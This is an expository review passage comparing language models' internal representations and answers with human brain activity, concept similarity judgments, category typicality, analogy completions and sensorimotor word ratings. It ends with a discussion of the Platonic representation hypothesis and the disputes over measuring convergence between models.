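The same study found a much stronger relationship for language models. Across 36 of them, performance on reasoning and knowledge tests correlated at 0.89 with the match to the brain. However, the people in the scanner were looking at photographs, while the language models were given written captions for those photographs, so the result is not evidence about how people process language. Several of the models were also closely related, such as an original and a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1, so they are not 36 independent cases.

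Language models can predict the brain's responses to images even in an animal without language. *Monkey See, Model Knew* compared vision and language models with brain recordings from four people and six macaques, using the same 1,000 captioned photographs. The overall pattern of predictions was very similar in the two species. A language model's ability to predict activity in human visual cortex is therefore poor evidence that language has shaped that cortex. A simpler explanation is that captions name the things in a picture that the visual systems of both species respond to.

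Listening to stories is a better test of language. Hong, Shao and Feng (2026), in *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations*, used magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the magnetic fields of brain activity many times a second. They recorded one person telling eight stories in Mandarin and then 22 people listening to the recordings. The analysis had four steps:

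1. Twenty other people and five language models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1, rated 766 verbs and nouns from the stories on ten dimensions, such as space, time, emotion and causality.
2. The researchers placed each word's ratings at the moments when the storyteller said it, and used them to predict the storyteller's brain activity.
3. They used this predicted activity to predict the activity of each listener.
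4. They measured how much the ratings added to the prediction:

added variance = R² with sound features and ratings − R² with sound features alone

The last step is important because high scores in such studies can have trivial causes. Brain activity follows the sound of speech, so anything that tracks the timing of words will predict some of it, even if it contains no information about meaning. Hong and colleagues therefore controlled for loudness, consonants, vowels, pitch and tone, and compared the real ratings with random ones that had the same timing. Neighbouring moments in a recording also resemble each other, which makes prediction easy if researchers fit on some moments and test on the ones next to them. Hong and colleagues avoided this by holding out one whole story at a time for testing.

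Ratings from people and from language models each explained some of the brain activity that the storyteller and listeners shared, about equally well overall. But the dimensions were related to one another somewhat differently in the models than in people. The largest differences were in animacy, emotion and socialness. Larger models came closer to the human pattern, though the researchers ranked the models by size using outside estimates because the exact sizes of the GPT models are not public.

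The study used ratings that the models gave when prompted, so it does not show how their internal activity relates to the brain. It also relied on a single storyteller, and the raters saw each word without its context. However, the ratings themselves show a similar pattern, as agreement between models and people increased with model size on eight of the ten dimensions, all except animacy and emotion.

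## Word meanings and categories in language models

As with images, researchers can study a language model's concepts through its activations or its answers to prompts. *Cat, Rat, Meow* (2025) uses both methods on 2,539 word triplets for which people judged which of two words is more similar to the third.

### Activations and answers from the same model

Researchers can check how well an open model's answers reveal its internal representations, which nobody can do for a person. *From Associations to Activations* (Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) tested this in eight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, using 5,000 common English nouns. In a forced-choice task, each model was given a noun and picked the two most related nouns from 16 candidates. Each noun had 313 trials, so that every other noun appeared once as a candidate. In a free-association task, the model produced five associated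 words, 126 times per noun. Two nouns counted as similar if they drew similar responses. The researchers then used representational similarity analysis (RSA) to compare these similarities with those in the model's activations.

| Compared with a model's activations | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Activations of the other seven models, averaged | 0.74 |
| The model's own forced choices | 0.43 |
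| FastText, an older set of word embeddings | 0.20 |
| The model's own free associations | 0.18 |
| BERT | 0.11 |

Other models' activations predicted a model's activations better than its own answers did. The forced-choice and free-association tasks also gave very different results, although they collected about the same number of responses. Schiekiera and colleagues explain that forced choice compares every noun with the same fixed set of words, whereas free association allows any word, so two nouns share few responses and the estimate of their similarity is noisy. The tasks differed most for abstract nouns, such as those for thoughts and feelings.

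Activations don't yield a single result either, because they depend on the text around the word. Forced choices correlated at 0.46 with activations recorded when the noun appeared in the task's instructions, but at 0.35 with activations averaged over 50 ordinary sentences. The best-matching layer also changed, from about 30% of the way through the network to about 72%.

A model's answers can therefore differ from its activations because the task measures its representations poorly, because the surrounding text has changed the activations, or because the model uses its representations differently when it answers. The answers can also be more human-like than the activations, as Du and colleagues found for the vision-language model Qwen2-VL.

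### Structure that changes with the task

An early study, *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2023), treated disagreement between tasks as a difference between models and people. The researchers estimated the similarities among 30 concepts, half of them tools and half reptiles or amphibians, in three ways. Dutch-speaking students in Belgium had listed the features of each concept, and small groups of American online workers judged triplets of words and rated pairs on a seven-point scale. The researchers compared the resulting structures using a squared Procrustes correlation, the share of variation in one structure that another accounts for. For people, the scores were 96% between features and triplets, 84% between features and ratings, and 72% between triplets and ratings, despite the differences in language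 and country.

They then gave the same tasks to GPT-3. The table shows how much of the variation in people's structures each of GPT-3's accounted for.

| GPT-3's task | People's features | People's triplets | People's ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features | 89% | 78% | 89% |
| Triplets | 82% | 80% | 69% |
| Ratings | 32% | 14% | 51% |

GPT-3's ratings also accounted for less than half of the variation in its other two structures. Suresh and colleagues suggest that people draw on a common core of concepts that changes little from task to task. A transformer computes each word's embedding from the surrounding text, so it may lack such a core.

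The context effects in the activations of newer models fit this idea. But most of the incoherence in GPT-3 comes from one task, and a model with stable concepts would produce the same pattern if it used a rating scale badly. The set of concepts also made coherence easy to achieve, because people's structures mainly separated the tools from the animals, with much less detail inside each group. Two tasks could agree closely by capturing little more than that division. Prompting models to reason step by step brought them closer to people, but made only some of them more consistent across tasks.

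### Which models give human-like answers

Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs*, looked for the properties that make a model's answers resemble people's. They tested 77 open models, from about 100 million to 42 billion parameters, on 128 of the THINGS concepts. Each model answered 35,000 questions asking which of two items is more similar to a third. From these answers the researchers fitted an embedding with 30 dimensions and compared it with the one that Hebart and colleagues had fitted to human choices. The score is

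R² = 1 − (squared distances that remain after Procrustes alignment) / (total squared spread of the human embedding)

A score of 1 would be a perfect match.

The best model, the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 14B, scored 0.492, and the worst, GPT-J 6B, scored 0.025. The middle model in the published ranking scored 0.299. Instruction tuning, which is further training on examples of requests and good responses, made the largest difference.

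| Model | Before instruction tuning | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.363 | 0.492 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.143 | 0.460 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.104 | 0.459 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.178 | 0.440 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.369 | 0.433 |
| Falcon 7B | 0.175 | 0.103 |
| Gemma 3 270M | 0.092 | 0.085 |

A regression on all the properties together explained 78% of the variance in the scores. Instruction tuning raised the predicted score by 0.13. Wider embeddings, wider internal layers and a longer maximum input each raised it by less. Training on images as well as text lowered the predicted score by 0.10, although few of the models were trained this way.

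The paper's results do not support the size of the attention heads, the parts of a transformer that mix information between words, as a main predictor, although the abstract also lists it as one. Head size had no significant effect in the regression, and its simple correlation with the score is 0.30 in the main text but 0.06 in the appendix. Parameter count correlated with the score (0.45) but explained nothing beyond what the other properties explained. Since wide models also tend to have many parameters, a regression on 77 models cannot separate the effects of width and parameter count very well. In the word ratings that Hong and colleagues collected, model size explained about 16% of the variance in similarity to individual raters.

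None of the standard benchmarks could replace the similarity test. Their correlations with similarity scores were 0.74 for BIG-Bench Hard (a set of varied reasoning problems), 0.71 for MMLU (exam questions), 0.68 for IFEval (following instructions), 0.61 for mathematics, 0.56 for GPQA (graduate-level science) and 0.36 for MUSR (multi-step reasoning). BIG-Bench Hard accounts for only 55% of the variance in similarity scores. Its correlation with IFEval is 0.44, so together they would account for about 70%, if all these figures come from the same models.

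As the link with IFEval suggests, the score depends on whether a model answers the question at all, as well as on what it knows about the items. Before instruction tuning, Qwen2.5 7B scored 0.104 and Qwen2.5 14B scored 0.363. Their concepts are unlikely to differ that much, and the smaller model probably often failed to do the task. The gain from instruction tuning is therefore poor evidence that a model's concepts become more human-like, though it is good evidence that its answers do. Later training does not always raise the score. OLMo 2 13B improved at every stage, from 0.299 to 0.414, but the 7B version rose from 0.179 to 0.357 and then dropped to 0.241 after the final stage.

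The procedure also lowers the scores somewhat. People saw photographs and picked the odd one out, while the models read single words. Some of these words are ambiguous. For example, the study's list classes "mouse" as an animal but defines it as the computer device.

### Broad categories and typical members

People treat some members of a category as more typical than others. They consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, for example. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models' activations contain both the categories and these differences in typicality. They digitised three classic psychology studies from the 1970s, covering 1,049 items in 34 categories, and compared them with the embeddings of more than 40 language models. The method needs access to activations, which ruled out closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude.

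To compare the models' categories with human ones, the researchers grouped each model's representations of words using k-means, an algorithm that sorts points into a chosen number of clusters so that each point is close to the centre of its cluster. They set the number of clusters to the number of human categories and scored the match with adjusted mutual information, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for identical groupings. Every model scored above chance. The average was about 0.45 for the embeddings that enter the first layer and about 0.55 at each model's best layer. BERT-large, with 340 million parameters, reached 0.60, which matched or exceeded the scores of models a hundred times its size.

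For typicality, they correlated people's ratings with the cosine similarity between each item and the name of its category, such as "robin" and "bird". This match was much weaker. BERT's input embeddings reached a correlation of 0.38, but most models trained to predict the next word stayed below 0.15. The layers with the best clusters matched people's ratings even less well than the input embeddings did.

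This is a narrow test of typicality, because another direction in the space might separate robins from penguins even when cosine similarity to the word "bird" is low. Models do better when prompted for related knowledge. *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?* (2026) asked models how likely a member of a category is to have a certain feature, and how likely something with that feature is to belong to the category. Across 64 statements, the models' answers correlated with people's average ratings at 0.38 to 0.85 for the first question and 0.34 to 0.77 for the second, depending on the model.

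### Compactness against detail

Shani and colleagues' main claim is that models and people make different trade-offs between compact categories and detailed ones. A few large categories are compact but lump different things together, while many small ones preserve detail but take more information to specify. Adapting ideas from information theory, they give every grouping a cost:

cost = complexity + β × distortion

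complexity = log₂ N − (1/N) Σ n log₂ n

distortion = (1/N) Σ (distance from an item to the centre of its group)²

N is the number of items, and n is the size of each group. The first sum runs over groups and the second over items. Complexity is the number of bits of information that knowing an item's group gives about which item it is. For eight items, complexity is 0 bits if they form one group, 1 bit if they form two groups of four, and 3 bits if each item has its own group. The weight β was 1 in the main comparison.

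The models' clusters were more efficient by the study's measure than the human categories for every number of clusters tested. Shani and colleagues conclude that language models compress information heavily, whereas people keep "inefficient" categories because these support flexible reasoning.

A small invented example shows why this conclusion is doubtful. Suppose a model places four animals along a line, with robin at 0, sparrow at 1, penguin at 5 and trout at 6. People group the three birds and leave the trout on its own, which gives a complexity of 0.81 and a distortion of 3.5, for a total of 4.31. K-means puts the penguin with the trout, which gives a complexity of 1 and a distortion of 0.25, for a total of 1.25. The k-means total is much lower, but only because the distances come from the model. The classic studies contain no positions for the items, so the distances for the human categories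 presumably also come from model embeddings. K-means chooses its clusters to make this distortion small, so a lower total is almost guaranteed. The result confirms that the models' spaces are not organised around human categories, but it is little evidence of how efficient those categories are in people's own representations.

Shani and colleagues also found no reliable relation between their compression measure and a model's MMLU score, and take this as a sign that compression is not what makes a model capable. *Learning is Forgetting* (2026) reports the opposite for another kind of compression. It measures how closely a model approaches the best possible compression of its training data for predicting text, and finds that this correlates with performance on six benchmarks across six families of open models. Both findings can be true, because a model can discard information that doesn't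 help prediction without sorting nouns into tight clusters. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) also gives a more positive account of what models learn from text, as its title indicates.

### Naming a member of a category

In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models, including the closed models GPT-6.1, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8, to answer prompts such as "Name a tree" in one word. Each model answered each of the 96 prompts up to eight times. Oak made up 95% of the models' answers for trees, whereas only 31% of people in an older American study named it first. Across the 20 categories with comparable human data, the most common answer made up 69% of the models' responses and 36% of people's.

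The procedures differed because the people listed as many examples as they could, and Parikh used only the first. The people were also American undergraduates from around 2004, though a broader group would probably have given more varied answers. A more serious objection is that a model nearly always gives its top-ranked answer, so it could rank trees just as people do and still answer "oak" every time. This can explain at most part of the difference. When Parikh counted each model's most frequent answer as one vote, the models' top answer matched people's in only five of the 14 categories with full human data. For fruit, 14% of people named oranges first, but only 3 of 828 model answers were oranges.

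The models' answers also aren't simply the most frequent words. Their top answer was the word most common in text, among all the answers they gave, in only 14 of the 96 categories. For example, "potato" is more common in text than "carrot", but "carrot" made up 92% of the answers for vegetables.

To find out when the uniformity arises, Parikh tested OLMo 3.1 32B at successive stages of training. Its answers matched the most common answer of the 105 models 23% of the time before any tuning and 54% after the first round of tuning on example responses. But tuning hardly changed how the model ranked the leading answers by probability. The most common answer ranked first in 68% of categories both before and after tuning. This supports the suspicion about the 77-model study that tuning can greatly change a model's answers without reorganising its concepts.

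### Completing analogies

Analogies test relations between concepts. In the classic parallelogram account, words are points in a space and a relation is the step from one point to another. To complete "A is to B as C is to D", one takes the step from A to B and applies it to C:

D = B − A + C

Earlier work had found that simpler rules, such as choosing a word similar to C, predict people's completions better than this rule does. In *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy*, Liu, Marjieh and colleagues (2026) revisited the question using 846 analogies and six models, each of which completed every analogy 40 times. They placed the models' and people's answers in GloVe, a set of word embeddings independent of the six models, and compared the average positions of the two groups of answers.

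| Compared with people's completions | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| Another random half of the people | 0.898 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.825 |
| o4-mini | 0.824 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.817 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.798 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.797 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.781 |

All six models matched people's answers reliably less well than two halves of the human sample matched each other. For "beggar is to poverty as child is to…", the models' top answer was "innocence", which no person gave. Sometimes the models' answers fit a different relation from the one people used. For "diary is to person as biography is to…", people answered "author", while the models' output was "subject".

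The models' completions differed from people's, but when 390 people rated how well the completions preserved the relation, five of the six models scored significantly higher than people did. The largest advantage was only 0.18 points on a seven-point scale. The advantage came mostly from a long tail of poor human answers, and it disappeared when Liu and colleagues compared only the most common answer from each group.

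These results concern outputs, and the distances come from GloVe rather than from the models' activations. They also suggest a similarity between models and people. Among the most common answers, raters preferred completions that fitted the parallelogram better, whether a person or a model had produced them. When Liu and colleagues adjusted GloVe to follow the parallelogram rule more closely, people's and models' completions both moved up in its ranking. The rule may therefore describe what people recognise as a good analogy, even if they often fail to produce one.

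## Sensory, bodily and abstract concepts in language models

People learn what a flower is partly by seeing, smelling and picking flowers, while a language model trained only on text learns from sentences about them. Theories of grounded cognition hold that sensory and bodily experience is part of what a word means to a person, which suggests that such a model's concept of a flower should be poorer than a person's. But people who have been blind from birth know a good deal about colours, so language must carry some sensory information. Researchers use language models to test how much of this information can be learned from text alone.

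### Rating how words involve the senses and the body

In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) compared models with two collections of human ratings, known as norms. For the Glasgow norms, 829 people rated 5,553 English words. Xu and colleagues used seven of the properties rated: valence (good or bad), arousal (exciting or calm), dominance (how much control a word makes people feel), size, gender association, concreteness, and how easy something is to imagine. They call these non-sensorimotor because none concerns a particular sense or movement. For the Lancaster norms, 3,500 people rated nearly 40,000 words from 0 to 5 on how much they experience each concept through each of six senses, including sensations inside the body, and through actions with each of five body parts. The two collections share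 4,442 words.

GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Gemini 1.0 Pro each rated the words four times. At first the models replied that they had no body and could not experience anything, so the researchers instead asked what "human beings" experience.

GPT-4's ratings correlated with people's average ratings at 0.93 for valence, 0.76 for touch, 0.66 for hand and arm actions, and 0.64 for arousal. These figures partly reflect how much people agree about each property, so Xu and colleagues also checked whether a model agreed with individual raters less than the raters agreed with one another. The table shows on how many dimensions they found no reliable shortfall.

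| Model | Non-sensorimotor (of 7) | Sensory (of 6) | Motor (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The sensory and motor comparisons used far fewer pairs of people (105 and 196 per dimension, against 22,730), which makes a shortfall harder to detect, so sample size cannot explain why more shortfalls appeared there. On vision, touch and hand actions, GPT-4's ratings agreed with those of individual raters slightly more than the raters agreed with one another, so even in 2023 the best model did not have a general sensory deficit.

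Xu and colleagues also combined the dimensions within each domain and applied RSA. They describe a decline in agreement between models and humans from non-sensorimotor to sensory to motor concepts, but the two model families differed. The GPT models' agreement was only about 0.02 lower in the sensory domain than in the non-sensorimotor domain, but about 0.21 lower in the motor domain. The Google models' agreement was more than 0.2 lower in both the sensory and motor domains, which did not differ reliably from each other.

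### Images, model size and movement

GPT-4 and Gemini were trained on images, while GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 were not. GPT-4 improved most over GPT-3.5 on the dimensions most closely related to vision in people's ratings. This relation explained 70% of the variance in GPT-4's improvement, compared with 26% for Gemini's improvement over PaLM 2. Xu and colleagues conclude that images were a major factor, but the models in each pair also differ in ways the companies have not disclosed.

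Results from newer models suggest that images may not be needed. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) had 21 models rate 751 nouns on 14 dimensions, five of them sensory. The table gives the average correlations between the models' ratings and people's on those five.

| Model | Sensory correlation |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.89 |
| Qwen3 8B (text only) | 0.81 |
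| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.73 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B (text and images) | 0.30 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.16 |

Qwen3 8B did much better than its counterpart that also handles images, although the two may differ in other ways. Larger models usually did better than smaller ones in the same family. The sensory deficit found in the ratings of most 2023 models has therefore largely disappeared in the best recent models, and a model can overcome most of it without being trained on images.

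Movement remains harder for the models. On self-motion, the only motor dimension in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a correlation of 0.58 and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 0.12. Xu and colleagues suggest that people may describe movements less often in text, or that motor concepts may depend more on having a body.

People also agree less when rating movement than when rating the senses. In *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* (Trott and Bergen, 2026), one person's ratings correlated with the average of the others' at about 0.64 for the senses but 0.47 for actions. Such disagreement lowers any model's correlation with people, but it cannot explain the motor shortfalls in the comparison with individual raters, because that comparison already accounts for disagreement.

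### Recovering sensory structure from text

Another test has models rate how similar two colours or two sounds are. In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 text descriptions of pairs of stimuli, such as codes for colours. Each prompt included three human ratings as examples. The researchers averaged ten model ratings per pair and compared the averages with human data.

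| Stimuli | Model | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|
| Pitch | GPT-4 | 0.92 |
| Loudness | GPT-3.5 | 0.89 |
| Colours | GPT-4 | 0.89 |
| Consonants | GPT-4 | 0.57 |
| Taste | GPT-3.5 | 0.54 |
| Timbre (instruments) | GPT-3.5 | 0.42 |

The reliability of the human ratings was 0.90 for pitch and 0.46 for consonants, so GPT-4 did about as well as could be expected on both. When the researchers arranged the stimuli so that similar ones lay close together, GPT-4's colour ratings produced the colour wheel. GPT-3's pitch ratings produced a spiral in which notes an octave apart are close, as they are for Western listeners.

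These results are compatible with the weaker sensory results in Xu and colleagues' study, because the studies tested different things. A model can place orange closer to red than to blue without being able to predict how much people experience "advisor" through hearing.

The models may also have worked out the answers from written facts. A colour code states how much red, green and blue a colour contains, and books on music explain octaves. When asked to explain its pitch ratings, GPT-4 mentioned octaves and harmonic ratios. Agreement was highest for pitch, loudness and colour, which numbers can describe, and lower for tastes and instruments. Memorised data cannot explain all the agreement, because the pitch and consonant data were new. GPT-4's training on images doesn't seem to explain the agreement either, since its advantage over the other two models was about as large for pitch (0.16)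 as for colour (0.15).

Sensory information can also be found in embeddings, without asking a model for ratings. In *Words that make SENSE*, Gupta, Mintz and Thomason (2026) predicted the Lancaster norms from three sets of embeddings learned from text. On words left out of the fit, the squared error was 29–46% lower than from always guessing the average rating. The errors were smallest for taste and smell, but most words have ratings close to zero on both, so small errors are easy to achieve. They are therefore weak evidence for Gupta and colleagues' interpretation that text captures these senses well.

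### Listing properties of abstract concepts

People connect abstract concepts such as justice, which they cannot see or touch, with feelings, situations and other people. To find out whether language models do the same, Chlapanis and colleagues repeated two experiments in which people had listed what came to mind for a word. In the first, each model gave four responses to each of 293 abstract nouns and repeated this ten times. Another model sorted the responses into four categories. For "sympathy", "hug" counts as sensorimotor, "friends" as social, "joy" as an internal state and "sun" as a verbal association.

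For each category, the researchers correlated its share of a model's responses with its share of people's responses across all the nouns, then averaged the four correlations.

| | Internal states and emotions | Verbal associations | Average correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 32.5% | 26.0% | 0.97 (ceiling) |
| GPT-5.4 | 13.5% | 44.7% | 0.30 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13.5% | 48.1% | 0.26 |
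| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.6% | 47.9% | 0.26 |

The best of the 21 models, Llama 3.1 70B, reached only 0.38, and larger models were not reliably better. In the second experiment, the task was to give five clues to help a partner guess a word. The highest correlation for abstract words was 0.37, against a ceiling of 0.92. The best score for concrete words was only 0.53, with almost the same ceiling, although Chlapanis and colleagues conclude that the gap is specific to abstract concepts.

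The ceilings are somewhat too high a target for the models because they show how well two groups of people would agree if the same coders sorted both groups' answers. In the experiments, different coders sorted the people's and the models' answers. The first experiment also compared people's answers in German with models' answers in English. These differences probably explain only a small part of the gap, because replacing the model coder with human coders hardly changed the scores, and the second experiment gave a similar result without translation.

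### Knowing a property and mentioning it

The same models did much better when rating words. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest average correlation across the 14 dimensions, 0.76 against a ceiling of 0.87. The two tasks used different words and categories, so Chlapanis and colleagues also compared results on the 93 words and three categories that both tasks included. On average, the models reached 78% of the human ceiling when rating but only 32% when listing.

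The researchers conclude that models can recover these dimensions when a question names them but do not draw on them as people do when answering freely. For example, a model might rate "justice" as strongly related to emotion, yet rarely mention an emotion when asked to list what it associates with justice. The listing result therefore suggests which knowledge a model uses first, but does not show that the rest is missing.

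The wording of the task explains little of the gap. When models were asked for 12 properties instead of four, their share of internal states was still about half the human level or less. Asking them to recall personal experiences made them less human-like. Asking for the first things an ordinary person would think of raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0.27 to 0.34 but barely changed GPT-5.4's.

Later training may contribute to the gap. With the same prompt, Qwen3 8B scored 0.45 before instruction tuning and 0.36 after, and Gemma 3 4B scored 0.41 before and 0.37 after. However, the untuned models needed extra examples to do the task, and these examples can influence which properties a model lists.

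Chlapanis and colleagues also used sparse autoencoders to look for related features in two Gemma 3 models. They first found features that were active just before a model produced nouns of a particular kind, such as social ones. They then measured these features' activity at the end of prompts asking for a word's properties, and compared it with human ratings of the word. For most dimensions, the best feature had a correlation of 0.6 to 0.8 with the ratings. Choosing the best of many features inflates these figures, but chance alone is very unlikely to produce such high correlations across 751 words.

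This supports the view that the information is available when the model begins its list. Strengthening a feature related to internal states also raised the share of listed properties that describe internal states by 9.4 percentage points. But the features are not pure measures of a dimension, because one sensory feature responds mainly to food. Chlapanis and colleagues treat this analysis as exploratory because both models belong to the same family.

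A prompt can also change how much sensory structure appears in a model's activations. Wang, Isola and Cheung (2025), in *Words That Make Language Models Perceive*, gave text-only Qwen3 models captions of pictures and sounds and asked them to imagine seeing or hearing what the captions described. They averaged the activations while the model wrote its response and compared them with those of a vision model and an audio model:

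alignment = average share of an item's k nearest neighbours that both models have in common

In the largest model, the instruction to "see" brought the activations closer to the vision model's and further from the audio model's, and the instruction to "hear" did the opposite. Neither instruction improved the match when the researchers used only the activations from reading the prompt. The match weakened when they removed sensory words from the generated text. The sensory structure therefore depends partly on what the model writes. The study compares language models with other models, so it does not show that the language models' activations became more like people's.

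### Fine-tuning on human ratings

If models already have much of the relevant information, a little training might make their ratings more human-like. In *How does fine-tuning improve sensorimotor representations in large language models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o-mini on Lancaster ratings of 2,358 words and tested it on 1,572 others. They used RSA to compare the model's ratings with people's.

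| Training | RSA score on English words |
|---|---|
| None | 0.19 |
| English ratings, senses and movement | 0.72 |
| Dutch ratings, senses only | 0.58 |

The fine-tuning data contained no ratings of the test words, so the information behind the model's ratings of those words must have come mostly from its original training. Fine-tuning on the Dutch sensory ratings also raised the score for the motor dimensions from 0.11 to 0.35. Fine-tuning on multiple-choice questions about perception helped much less, and the model's ratings did not improve on five of the 11 dimensions. The low starting score may partly reflect the prompt or the measure, since *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings* (2025) found that the same model's ratings were broadly similar to people's without fine-tuning.

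Wu and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning reorganised the model's semantic space, mainly because the model matched people most closely on different words after training than before. But they measured only the model's answers, and a change in how the model turns its representations into ratings could have the same effect. Such a change would also explain why training on another question format helped so little.

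### Whether ratings show a representation

A human-like rating is good evidence that a model knows how people describe a concept, but much weaker evidence that it represents the concept as they do. Xu and colleagues argue that a model's ratings reflect its internal representations because it has to use them to answer. This is true in a weak sense, since something inside the model must distinguish words it rates high from words it rates low. But the question was what humans experience, and a person born without a sense of smell could also answer it from what others say about roses.

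Both sets of norms were public before the four models were released, so some of the ratings may have been in the training data. Memorising ratings would make the models look more human-like, so it cannot explain the shortfalls.

Trott and Bergen tested whether GPT-4's ratings of words' sensory and bodily associations can replace people's in an analysis. They used 112 ambiguous words, each in four sentences, because a rating of "market" alone does not show whether someone is thinking of a fish market or the stock market. GPT-4's ratings correlated with people's at 0.45 to 0.75, depending on the dimension. Like people's ratings, they differed more between two senses of a word than between two uses of the same sense. In people's ratings, a word's more dominant meanings tended to have stronger sensory and bodily associations. With GPT-4's ratings, this effect was less than a third as large on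 one measure and not reliable on another. Replacing people's ratings with GPT-4's can therefore change a study's conclusion, even when the two are fairly similar.

Even accurate ratings cannot show how much people's concepts depend on experience. In *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025) point out that language may contain rich sensory information, which would make learning from text less distinct from learning from the senses. They also ask whether the balance between the two differs in languages such as Chinese, whose characters stand for whole units of meaning. Most of the evidence is in English, but *Chinese sensorimotor and embodiment norms for 3,000 lexicalized concepts* (2026) now provides Mandarin ratings on the same 11 sensory and motor dimensions.

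## Whether more capable models become more human-like

Discussions of convergence in AI often conflate three claims: that models agree with one another, that they agree with people, and that agreement grows as models become more capable. Each can be true without the others. In the hybrid-image test, for example, ResNet-50 and CORnet-S made nearly the same errors as each other but very different errors from people. Showing that what models share is also human-like therefore requires a further comparison with people.

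### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when they are trained on different data, for different purposes and on different kinds of input. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things. According to the hypothesis, pictures and sentences are like those shadows, and training on enough of them recovers the structure of the world behind them.

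"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gives three reasons to expect convergence. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so training on more tasks narrows the options. Larger networks can compute more functions, so they are more likely to reach the best solution, if there is one. Deep networks also tend towards simple solutions, which should stop large ones from using their extra capacity to solve the same problem in very different ways.

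Huh and colleagues also derive convergence mathematically for an idealised world of separate events, in which every event produces its own unique image and its own unique caption. A model sees the images and learns to tell pairs that occurred close together in time from random pairs. Its best solution gives images a and b the similarity

similarity(a, b) = log [P(a and b occur together) / (P(a) × P(b))] + constant

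If images a and b each occur with probability 0.1 and occur together with probability 0.05, they occur together five times as often as chance predicts, and the similarity a model learns between them is log 5 (about 1.6) plus a constant. Captions of the same events occur together with the same probabilities, so a model trained only on captions learns the same similarities.

Real captions leave out most of what a picture shows, and no picture clearly conveys the sentence "I believe in the freedom of speech". Huh and colleagues acknowledge that the derivation does not cover such cases. They suggest that in those cases the amount of shared information limits how far two models can agree. They also expect convergence only among systems that do many tasks well, not among narrow ones such as a program that predicts protein structure.

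"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" makes its clearest comparison with human perception using colour. It estimates how similar colours are from how often they occur together in images, and compares the result with similarities from language models. Both roughly match the layout of human colour perception. This match is easier than most, because human colour vision has only three dimensions.

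### Counting shared neighbours

To compare an image model with a language model, Huh and colleagues used 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and their captions:

1. Give the pictures to the image model and the captions to the language model.
2. For each picture, find the ten other pictures with the most similar embeddings.
3. For its caption, find the ten other captions with the most similar embeddings.
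4. Count how many of the same items appear in both lists, and divide by ten.
5. Average the result over all 1,024 items.
6. Repeat this for every pair of layers and keep the highest score.

In symbols, with k neighbours per item,

score = average of |picture neighbours ∩ caption neighbours| / k

If a picture of a harbour and its caption share three of their ten neighbours, that item scores 0.3. Two unrelated models would average 10/1,023, or about 0.01.

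The measure ignores how a model relates very different things. Huh and colleagues chose it partly because the exact similarity between, say, an orange and Bill Gates may not matter, and partly because centred kernel alignment (CKA) had shown only a very weak trend. But most image models fall furthest short of people in representing broad relations between unlike things, so a model could score highly and still have the largest known difference from people.

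In the 2024 results, language models that predicted text better also shared more neighbours with image models. The score reached only 0.16, meaning that 16% of neighbours matched. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining mismatch was noise or a sign of major differences.

They also compared 78 image models with one another. Models that did well on more of 19 classification tasks had more similar representations. However, 60 of the 78 were ResNets trained by contrasting pictures with one another, at least nine of them on synthetic images. The weaker models' representations may have differed because their training pictures were so different, rather than because the models were less capable.

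### Disputes over the trend

Larger models can score higher for reasons unrelated to what they have learned. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that CKA gives wide layers a positive score even when two representations are independent, and that deeper models offer more pairs of layers from which to pick the best. To correct for both, they shuffled the items of one model so that the pairs no longer corresponded, recomputed the best score many times, and took a high value from these results as a threshold:

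calibrated score = (score − threshold) / (1 − threshold), or zero if this is negative

Across 204 pairs of image and language models, the correlation between language ability and CKA, a measure of similarity in overall geometry, fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after calibration. The correlation between language ability and shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which items are neighbours but not on the overall geometry. They call this view the Aristotelian hypothesis.

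The correction may go too far. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) found that it reversed the CKA trend for one family of language models, from 0.68 to −0.85. They traced the reversal to calibrating the maximum over layers. When they compared fixed layers instead, the trend kept its direction. They consider it an open question whether the overall geometry is converging.

Comparing models with their untrained versions shows that a raw CKA score can mean little. Across 14 language models, *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports an average CKA of 0.864 before training and 0.612 after it. A similar design can evidently make networks look alike before they have learned anything.

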